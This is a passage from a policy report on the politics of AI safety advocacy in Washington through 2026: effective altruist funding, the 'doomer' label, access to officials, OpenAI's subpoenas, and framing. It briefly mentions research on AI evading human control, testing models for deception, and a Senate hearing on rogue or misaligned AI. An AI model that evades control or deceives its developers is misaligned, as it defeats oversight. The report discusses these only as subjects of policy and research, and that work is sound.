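Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* could not have fallen as far as it did in Zhang's experiment if they had already dismissed the journal. This is evidence against the strong version of some advocates' claim that neutrality is no longer possible because Republicans who distrust experts will treat any expert group as Democratic. The survey of state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues is further evidence against it, since both parties ranked academics and think tanks highly as advisers on AI's ethical and social effects. However,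 both sets of data are at least four years old, and legislators may have become less patient since.

Expert advice can come to look partisan when only one party uses it. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report safety test results. This was a modest, technical demand, but Republicans had a reason to oppose it once a Democratic president had signed it. A group that advises only the people in power will therefore look partisan after the next election, however careful its reports are. It can reduce that risk by giving the minority's staff the same briefing at the same time.

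Open advocates argue the opposite, that people trust them more because their aims are plain. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He said outsiders could not easily tell whether to believe its stated motives, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). A group that publishes its bill avoids some of that suspicion.

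Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) provide the nearest experimental evidence in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"*, which re-examines Zhang's study. The endorsement had larger effects on people who had thought *Nature* unlikely to endorse a candidate. They may have been punishing the journal because they had expected it to stay neutral, in which case a group that is open about its advocacy from the start would have less to lose. But people who expected the endorsement may already have trusted *Nature* less. The experiment did not compare a neutral group with an open advocate, so it cannot show that officials trust the advocate more.

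People who work on AI policy have a similar disagreement. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the field's strongest assets were the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and he feared that a badly run popular movement would ruin both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called this "anti-politics". He expects Congress to write AI laws anyway, and to listen to whichever organized groups turn up.

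An organization can find it difficult to offer neutral expertise and advocate openly at the same time. The Center for AI Safety, known for its research, hired John Sherman as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the right reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted his words, but the center depends on its scientific reputation and could not easily keep him.

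It makes sense to put model testing and lobbying in separate organizations, so that a campaigner's mistake does less harm to the credibility of the test results. Separate names are not enough, because opponents will look for shared leaders and donors. A testing group that shares either with a lobbying group should disclose the connection before it publishes its results.

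## Effective altruist funding and the origin of the doomer label

The same few donors, most of them connected to effective altruism, fund much of the AI safety work in Washington. Their opponents argue that this money manufactured the fear of AI, and they call its recipients doomers. The accusation is partly true, and a policy group that takes the money needs to know which parts it will have to answer for and which it can dispute.

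### The money on record

The biggest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative database of nonprofits. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple have given away more than $4 billion. The largest share went to global health, including work against malaria, but they also pay for AI safety research, policy advocacy and lobbying.

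Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* listed many of the early AI grants. The figure for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, comes from Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

| Recipient | Grant | Date | What the money supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million, then $42 million | Before its 2019 launch, then 2021 | Research on technology policy |
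| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | The group behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | The first fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks |
| RAND, a large think tank | $5.5 million, then $10 million | April and May 2023 | Research on advanced AI, then on biosecurity |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | By September 2026 | AI safety research |

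RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both RAND grants as he saw fit. He had been CSET's founding director, and in September 2023 he joined a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, also received several grants. One in 2020 funded the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first grant to RAND, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed other policy groups a detailed plan for licensing AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the plan was not yet final and that no donor could influence RAND's findings. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for the plan, but the request for secrecy made the episode look worse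 once the email became public.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and personally. Encode lists that fund and the Future of Life Institute among its supporters, according to The Stanford Review. Tallinn has also given about half a million dollars to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found, received $1 million from Moskovitz and Tuna about a decade ago and now funds Redwood Research and Encode. It also campaigns directly. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarizes a Washington Post investigation that found the institute and two other groups, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation, had teamed up with online influencers to warn about superintelligent AI.

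### The Horizon fellowship

Horizon finds people with technical skills, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and trains them for government. It then helps them get one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments or think tanks, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy explains. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of such fellows while they work for the government. Horizon is now recruiting for 2027, and its advertisement on a Rutgers careers page lists the White House and the Department of War among past placements.

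By October 2023, the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The senators were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder wants a particular policy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document weakens part of this reply. In it, the funder described the fellowship as open to candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks,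 although it also promised to value ideological diversity. Horizon later left that language out of its description of the program.

Neither organization would tell Politico how much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy after the first grant. Horizon's tax filing shows revenue of $11,937,990 in 2022, according to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. A separate database of grants, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The public filing omits donors' names, but the two grants add up to exactly the reported revenue, which leaves little doubt that the couple's organizations supplied all of Horizon's money in its first year. The often-quoted $3 million is therefore too low.

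Horizon's funders are now harder to identify. Grantable lists about $10.9 million in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds for clients who can stay anonymous. Moskovitz and Tuna keep some money in such funds, but so do many other donors. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

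### How "doomer" became a political insult

Long before anyone applied it to AI, "doomer" meant someone who expected society to collapse. It became a useful insult for people who opposed AI rules after effective altruism lost its good reputation and journalists discovered the movement's money in Washington.

Effective altruism had grown steadily until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's public face, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes several difficult years afterward.

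Politico's article appeared less than a year after the collapse. The academics it quoted wanted more regulation of AI. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect bias and privacy, and that a licensing system would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights, objected that the donors' influence was "all kind of hidden".

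In Techdirt's *2023*, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt used public databases to estimate that effective altruists had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Early the next year, VentureBeat covered a debate among policy experts over a "web" of effective altruists in Washington. People also came to worry about catastrophic risk through defense work. Mark Beall, one of the people VentureBeat interviewed on the subject, said he had been head of AI policy at the Defense Department.

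In 2024, technology companies and investors campaigned against SB 1047, and some portrayed it as a doomer project. This was easy because the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, had received money from Open Philanthropy.

Weiss-Blatt later raised her estimate to over $1 billion. She added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute to two earlier totals of $500 million and $883 million, according to a copy of her post in the link collection *Test Information Space*. The increase came from counting one more organization, not from a sudden rise in spending. By November 2025, David Sacks was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune.

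Longer investigations followed in 2026. In late April the Bull Moose Project, a self-described populist-conservative group, published a report on a "$43 billion pipeline" of effective altruist and Anthropic money, according to the group's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). In May Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) blamed Chinese state media and foreign billionaires instead. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, the conservative blogger DataRepublican announced a map of the whole effective altruist network, and The Stanford Review accused the network of planning the public alarm.

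By then the administration had joined the attack. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House mocked the movement's concern for shrimp in a memo. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes the movement as an easy target because its members are mostly young, male, white, highly educated and left-leaning. Despite these attacks, 63 percent of Americans in a Politico poll that Forlini cites saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

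In 2023, critics feared that these donors would protect the leading AI companies from necessary rules. In 2026, the loudest critics cited much the same list of grants but feared that the donors would stop AI development with too many rules.

### Testing the accusations

A recorded grant proves that one organization gave money to another. A shared background, such as an old job or a mutual friend, shows that people know each other and may think alike. To prove coordination, an accuser needs evidence that people agreed to act together, such as messages, contracts or a plan.

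The grants fall well short of proving Sacks's claim that donors created the public's distrust of AI. The grants are real, and Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that warnings about extinction make people more worried about catastrophe. But much of the money paid for technical research that few voters see, and people have other reasons to dislike AI, such as fear for their jobs. Sacks, an investor who opposes licensing, also has an interest in blaming donors.

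The charge that the network is a branch of the Democratic Party is better supported. The Bull Moose Project counts $135 million in political donations by Moskovitz, all to Democrats. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. But the policy work is more bipartisan than the donations. Two of Schumer's three partners with Horizon fellows were Republicans. The Bull Moose Project itself complains that the network is copying California's SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, where no such bill can pass without Republican votes.

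Critics on both the left and right suspect that the donors want rules that would help Anthropic, a company they have close ties to. Moskovitz invested in it in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy program officer, sat on its board in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Tuna told Forbes India that in early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". This answers the charge that they want to get richer, but it does not remove the conflict completely, because their grant budget still grows when Anthropic does.

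Whether the rules would help Anthropic depends on how legislators write them. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies but not startups. Raji expected that only rich companies could meet the terms of a license. SB 53 fits Levine's description fairly well because its main duties don't apply to smaller companies, while a license required of every developer would fit Raji's.

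The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, makes the most specific claim of coordination. It alleges that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, an open letter from AI company employees and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated campaign for a slowdown. Most of its evidence concerns shared background. The founders of METR and Redwood Research have had accounts on the movement's online forum since 2014, several of their researchers used to work for effective altruist organizations, and some of the people involved have dated, married or lived together. The field is so small that a reporter would find such ties even if nobody had planned a campaign.

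The paper's timeline is also weaker than it looks. It includes the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced two days after the attack became public, and notes that Anthropic was the top contributor to his campaign. But House members had released a draft of the bill in June, before the attack. The attack was real, and the two companies involved disclosed it.

According to the paper, the open letter signed by 1,300 employees credited Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, with organizational support. That is a documented joint act, though the organizers disclosed it themselves. The paper also reports that The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation, so he had clearly arranged some publicity in advance. Encode's general counsel reposted him within 15 minutes and may have known the resignation was coming. The paper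 presents no message, payment or plan that connects Coxon's resignation to the investigation by METR and Redwood or to Dario Amodei's call for slower development.

DataRepublican's objection is mainly philosophical and holds that effective altruists multiply a tiny chance of extinction by an almost infinite loss, so any risk above zero can justify extreme measures. Some arguments about the far future have this weakness, but the objection does not apply to people who think the risk is large, as Coxon does. DataRepublican writes as a Christian who sees the movement as a rival faith, and asks readers for paid subscriptions. Neither fact makes the argument wrong, but readers should know both before relying on the network map.

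DataRepublican also accuses the movement of putting future catastrophes ahead of children with malaria. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Khaleej Times that AI gets the most emphasis now but that global health has received much more money for many years. Forbes India's account of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving supports him. But donors can spend most of their money on health and still dominate a small field like AI safety, so his reply does not settle the argument about Washington.

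### How to check a funding claim

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* combines $5.9 billion that donors have already "deployed" with $37.8 billion that they have promised. About 86 percent of the headline figure was therefore unspent. Much of the promised money depends on pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so its value will rise and fall with the company's shares.

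The Bull Moose Project attributes $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion to Coefficient Giving. According to InfluenceWatch, Coefficient and Good Ventures had reported "over $4 billion" for all their grants by February 2026, so the $3.9 billion must include grants for malaria prevention, vitamin A supplements and clean water. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* gives a higher total of $7 billion, which includes money from other donors.

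The $5.9 billion figure is plausible as a total for everything these donors support. Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to effective altruism, counts $1.25 billion from six grantmakers in 2025 alone. But in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's president, Buzzetti, rounded the total up to $6 billion and described all of it as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". His organization puts political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of that amount. The published summary does not divide the rest between AI and other causes or give the years it covers, so readers cannot use it to work out how much the donors spent on AI policy.

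Readers can check claims about individual grants against tax filings. Most nonprofits file a yearly Form 990 that lists their revenue and the grants they made, but the public copy usually omits their donors' names, so the donor's filing is often more useful than the recipient's. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with affiliated nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so a search for its name can miss grants that Good Ventures paid. Recipients can also file under another name. The Foundation for American Innovation, for example, appears in one list of Tallinn's grants as Lincoln Network.

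Databases that collect these filings save time but contain errors. The grants to Horizon that Grantable lists for 2022 to 2024 add up to $30.1 million, but Horizon's revenue for those years was only $29.4 million. Part of the problem is timing, because Grantable dates the large Good Ventures grant to 2023, while Horizon seems to have recorded it in 2022. Totals for a whole network can also count the same money twice. For example, Tallinn has given to Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants, so a careless count could include both his donation and the grants Longview makes with it.

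The Federal Election Commission publishes donations by name, so anyone can add up Moskovitz's gifts to candidates, parties and super PACs. Those records won't show money he gave to a 501(c)(4). Readers may also need to check whose donations a percentage describes. In the Bull Moose Project's summary, 99.8 percent of the whole $611 million went to Democrats. In Buzzetti's announcement, 99.8 percent is the share for donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. It is unlikely that both are right.

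The $611 million also seems to include money from people with little connection to AI safety. The Bull Moose Project lists LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as a main funder, but its summary gives no evidence that he is an effective altruist. His donations to Democrats are public, but the group would need to show separately that they count as effective altruist money.

The same questions apply to the people who repeat a total. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* shows that when the New York Post covered the report, it also quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the industry's election network, Leading the Future. Both the Bull Moose Project and Leading the Future want Congress to override state AI laws. The Bull Moose Project's numbers may still be correct, but legislators should know about this shared goal before using them.

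### What a group can do about the money

Refusing the money is the clearest answer and usually the most expensive. A group the size of the Center for AI Policy that turned down a $1 million grant might need ten donors at $100,000 each to replace it. Refusal also protects a group less than its leaders may hope, because the Stanford Review used forum accounts and past jobs as evidence, and refusing a grant doesn't change those.

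Finding more donors makes a group less dependent on any one of them, but it takes staff time, and the new donors may have the same weakness as the old. AI company employees are heavily exposed to the companies' fortunes, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are too. Chen asked several people in the field how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose most of their value within two years. One passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Ten donors who all hold Anthropic shares could run short of money in the same month, and a skeptical senator would see them as one donor. A smaller gift from someone with no stake in AI, or from a donor the other party trusts, may be worth more politically, but such donors may want a say in what the group works on.

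Disclosure takes little effort, although it can drive away donors who want to stay anonymous and give critics material. Weiss-Blatt built her first estimate partly from data that effective altruist organizations had published. But secrecy did not keep Politico from reporting on Horizon and RAND, and it became part of the story. A useful disclosure gives each large donor's name, the amount, its share of the budget, any conditions, and whether the donor owns part of an AI company. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted this kind of openness about where Horizon's fellows came from.

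Explaining the funding takes more skill. Robinson admits that effective altruism's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and a congressional aide with half an hour for AI has no time to learn the moral philosophy behind them. A group can spend the whole meeting defending views about shrimp that its staff do not hold. Tuna prefers to discuss the ideas and avoid the label, but this stops working once somebody asks about the label. Changing a funder's name does not help much either, because the Bull Moose Project writes "formerly Open Philanthropy" after Coefficient's name.

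It makes sense for most groups to disclose all their funding and explain it only when someone asks. The explanation can be two sentences, one saying who the donor is and one naming something the group has published or supported that the donor would not have liked. If a group cannot think of such an example, better communication will not solve its problem. Refusing a donor's money is worthwhile mainly when a group needs allies who would reject it over that donor, as Hawley or Casar might over Anthropic.

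## What the doomer label did to access to officials

The access that groups lose because of the doomer label is hard to measure, since officials who avoid a group for that reason rarely say so. Committees publish their witness lists and departments announce senior appointments, but a declined meeting usually leaves no record. Lobbying reports name the chamber or agency a group contacted, but not the official. Most evidence about meetings therefore comes from the groups, which have an interest in telling donors that officials listen to them.

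### Access from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, people who warned about advanced AI could get access to Congress. That July, a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley took testimony from Dario Amodei and the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Jeff Alstott of RAND had already circulated his licensing plan on Capitol Hill. Both happened before Politico's October investigation made the donors behind such work a political issue.

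In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had threatened to resign if Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined its new AI Safety Institute. They objected to his ties to effective altruism. The Commerce Department appointed him anyway in April.

The other signs of cooling in 2024 concern bills and money more than meetings. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after opponents had called it a doomer project, but he gave other reasons. One government relations professional believed that press coverage had also made donors more cautious. The Center for AI Policy's total count of its meetings with congressional offices does not show whether meetings became harder to get.

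Trump's return in 2025 reduced AI policy groups' access to the executive branch more than the doomer label had. Groups that wanted mandatory tests would have lost access there even if nobody had called them doomers, because Sacks was advising Trump on AI. In Congress, the Center for AI Policy reported meetings with increasingly senior staff until it ran out of money.

Many congressional offices were not following AI policy. In March 2026 Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat studying for a master's degree in computer science, guessed that perhaps 25 House members were paying serious attention to it, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*. He thought the rest lacked a technical background. If his guess was roughly right, a safety group would have struggled to get meetings regardless of its reputation.

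### The opening of spring 2026

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, sat on the panel for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". A conservative was now raising the doomers' main question. But the roundtable did not commit anyone to a bill, and other members asked about pornographic fakes, energy use and how to attract AI firms to their districts.

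The White House was more selective. The staff who spent months preparing an order on model reviews consulted a range of industry executives, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. But in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a senior official says that when Anthropic employees asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

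This is the most direct evidence of a lost meeting, but it comes from an unnamed official and concerns a company, not a nonprofit. Anthropic had also fallen out with the administration that year, and Trump's allies thought it employed too many Democrats, so the label was at most one of several reasons for losing the meeting.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had no such trouble in Congress. The day after Trump signed the smaller order in June, Altman met Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer and Bernie Sanders, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. He was promoting a plan that included mandatory review of models, which many safety groups also wanted. Leaders of both parties were evidently willing to hear that proposal from the head of a large company.

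### Two opposite movements in autumn 2026

In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, lawmakers sought advice. Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risk, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Nate Soares recalled that the House members who came to see him that month asked basic questions such as "How much time do we have?"

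Trump administration officials publicly attacked effective altruism and the push for AI safety. In the week that Trump called fears of AI a hoax, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X from the account of its technology chief, Emil Michael. The post was part of a series of pro-AI memes that Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. Michael also told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, according to Forlini.

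A memo against effective altruism began circulating in the White House the following week. Its author wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued "shrimp over families", and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, report that the author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House, although Khaleej Times called it a White House memo. It is therefore better evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to believe than of an official policy on whom officials should meet.

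Some members of Congress pressed ahead despite the attacks. The day after Trump's "hoax" post, three Republicans and seven Democrats asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal were seeking a vote on their own bill. Johnson instead canceled a day of votes, so the House left early for its pre-election recess.

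The two branches were behaving differently at the end of the month. On 29 September Johnson joined Trump and AI executives at the White House, where he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The next day, Hawley's subcommittee heard five witnesses on rogue AI. They included Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had criticized the company's safety practices.

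Even Anthropic, the memo's main target, kept some access to the White House. It was among the six companies that signed Trump's voluntary accord on 29 September, five days after Axios revealed the memo.

The witness list is the strongest evidence of access that autumn because anyone can check it. But it mainly reflects the interests of one chairman, Hawley, who was already investigating OpenAI. The evidence about what the senators understood is weaker. thezvi relies on a viewer who thought most of them clearly understood "misalignment", in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. That viewer shared the witnesses' worries and came away "incredibly encouraged". Soares also had reasons to remember his meeting as a turning point, though the lawmakers' public proposals make his account plausible.

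Access to Congress grew while the attacks were at their loudest, so the label cannot have been the main influence on it. The AI incidents and Coxon's warning explain the growth better. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, thought most politicians were hearing directly from a researcher for the first time. The label may still have discouraged some cautious Republicans, since this evidence would not include a meeting that an aide quietly dropped.

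### Blame for the attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about AI causing human extinction, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

About two years earlier, the suspect had joined a public chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had posted 34 messages but had no other involvement with the group. A moderator had warned him for writing that it was "time to actually act". After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages as part of a routine ban, then stopped because investigators might need them. Other groups with open forums should decide in advance to keep such records, because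 deleting them could look like a cover-up.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers" for the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* adds that an account in the suspect's name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Altman also thought heated rhetoric might increase the danger. But he accepted that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, according to The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house*.

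The suspect's writings make it plausible that the attack was linked to extinction fears, but they do not show that any group encouraged violence. His mental health became an issue in the case. At a July hearing, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The attack gave companies a way to make any extinction warning sound irresponsible. There is little sign that it kept advocates out of Congress, since Soares had his busiest meeting five months later.

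### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee. Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of its critics.

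OpenAI's requests went well beyond Musk. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the company asked Encode for its communications about SB 53 and asked another group about SB 1047. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the company wanted to know about every congressional office he had spoken to (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*). An aide who expects a private conversation to reach a company's lawyers has reason to say less, although no official has publicly reported doing so.

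OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas by arguing that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode had filed a brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned stakes in its competitors, The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports.

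OpenAI could reasonably have asked about the group's funding without demanding its correspondence about state bills. The amount of information OpenAI sought also troubled a judge in the case. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

Free legal help saved Encode thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston learned that he did not have to hand over everything OpenAI had requested, but every insurer he approached refused to cover his organization, the Midas Project, against legal costs, and at least one mentioned the lawsuit. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a single large legal bill could have closed it.

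The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, or keep Encode from working with other groups to influence Congress. Encode helped lead the letter to Schumer and Jeffries after the midterms.

### Pressure on tax status

In September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that told the IRS to make sure no tax-exempt organization finances political violence. It does not mention AI, but after the firebomb attack a hostile official could have tried to apply the memorandum to groups that warn of extinction. Such a case would need evidence that a group had paid for violence, and a suspect's messages in a public chat would not provide that.

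No tax action against a named AI safety group had come to light by early December 2026. The IRS keeps its examinations confidential, so one could be under way, but it publishes the names of organizations whose exemptions it revokes. The September attacks on effective altruism were speeches, posts and a memo, not tax proceedings.

A group's own election work is the more realistic danger. Anyone can send the IRS a complaint about a tax-exempt organization, so an opponent does not need the president's help. A charity that shares staff with a super PAC should keep time sheets and separate accounts, because it may have to prove that its money did not pay for campaigning.

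### What happened when groups answered the label

Anthropic mainly denied the connection. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", and her brother has insisted that he is not a member. The 2026 memo named both of them anyway. Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky made the connection hard to deny convincingly. A denial works better when the claim is narrow and a document can disprove it. Johnston could point to his tax filing when OpenAI suspected that Musk was paying him, although he still had to find a lawyer.

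The Centre for Effective Altruism chose to explain the movement instead. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told Khaleej Times in November that people were now curious about it, and he saw attendance at the movement's October conference in New York as a sign of recovery. People who attend the conference are already interested, so attendance is weak evidence of how Washington views the movement. There is no public evidence that the explanation changed any official's mind.

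Other advocates changed their vocabulary. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. He stopped using phrases like "recursive self-improvement" with strangers because the words meant nothing to them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he now tells them, "I think we might all die." He says people usually want to hear more. Such bluntness is easy to understand, but it also fits the doomer stereotype. Some videos that safety groups support are milder and discuss jobs or strange behavior by existing models.

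Groups also used other messengers. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. However, view counts measure public attention rather than access to officials.

People who had worked inside government or an AI company seem to have done better with officials. Beall got his seat at the roundtable as a former Pentagon official, and Coxon's resignation prompted the requests for meetings in September. A former employee of an AI company is harder to dismiss as an outsider who doesn't understand the technology. But critics examined Coxon's personal ties within days, so a group that relies on someone like this should first disclose any link between that person and its own staff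 or donors.

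## Framing AI safety as national security or consumer protection

Framing means choosing the problem that a policy is supposed to solve. Changing the frame usually changes the bill, whereas a group can change its vocabulary or messenger and keep the same bill. Legislators worried about China getting American technology think of export controls, while those worried about unsafe products think of tests and lawsuits. The frame also affects which committee gets the bill, because congressional committees cover different subjects.

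| Frame | Policies it leads to | Committees and agencies | Whom it attracts | Whom it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Limits on chip exports, government tests for hacking and weapons risks | Foreign affairs, armed services, homeland security; Commerce and Energy Departments | Republican China hawks, security-minded Democrats | Democrats who fear surveillance and military AI |
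| Consumer protection | Tests before release, outside audits, liability | Commerce and judiciary committees; Federal Trade Commission (FTC), courts | Most Democrats, Republican populists | Republicans who oppose regulation |
| Child safety | Age checks, limits on chatbots for minors | Commerce and judiciary committees; FTC, state attorneys general | Both parties, especially religious conservatives | Defenders of online privacy and free speech |
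| Jobs | Retraining, income support, taxes on AI profits | Labor and tax committees; Labor Department | Progressives, unions, some populists | Pro-business members of both parties |

### National security

In the national security frame, the danger comes from an enemy, such as a hacker, a terrorist trying to make a biological weapon, or the Chinese military. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says its purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect it from AI-related security threats. It also co-sponsored SB 1047, which looked more like a product safety law. Security bills can attract support from both parties. In June 2026 a House committee passed one on AI by 29 votes to 0, according to Penta.

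The China part of the national security frame works better with conservatives. In focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get advanced chips and use them against the United States.

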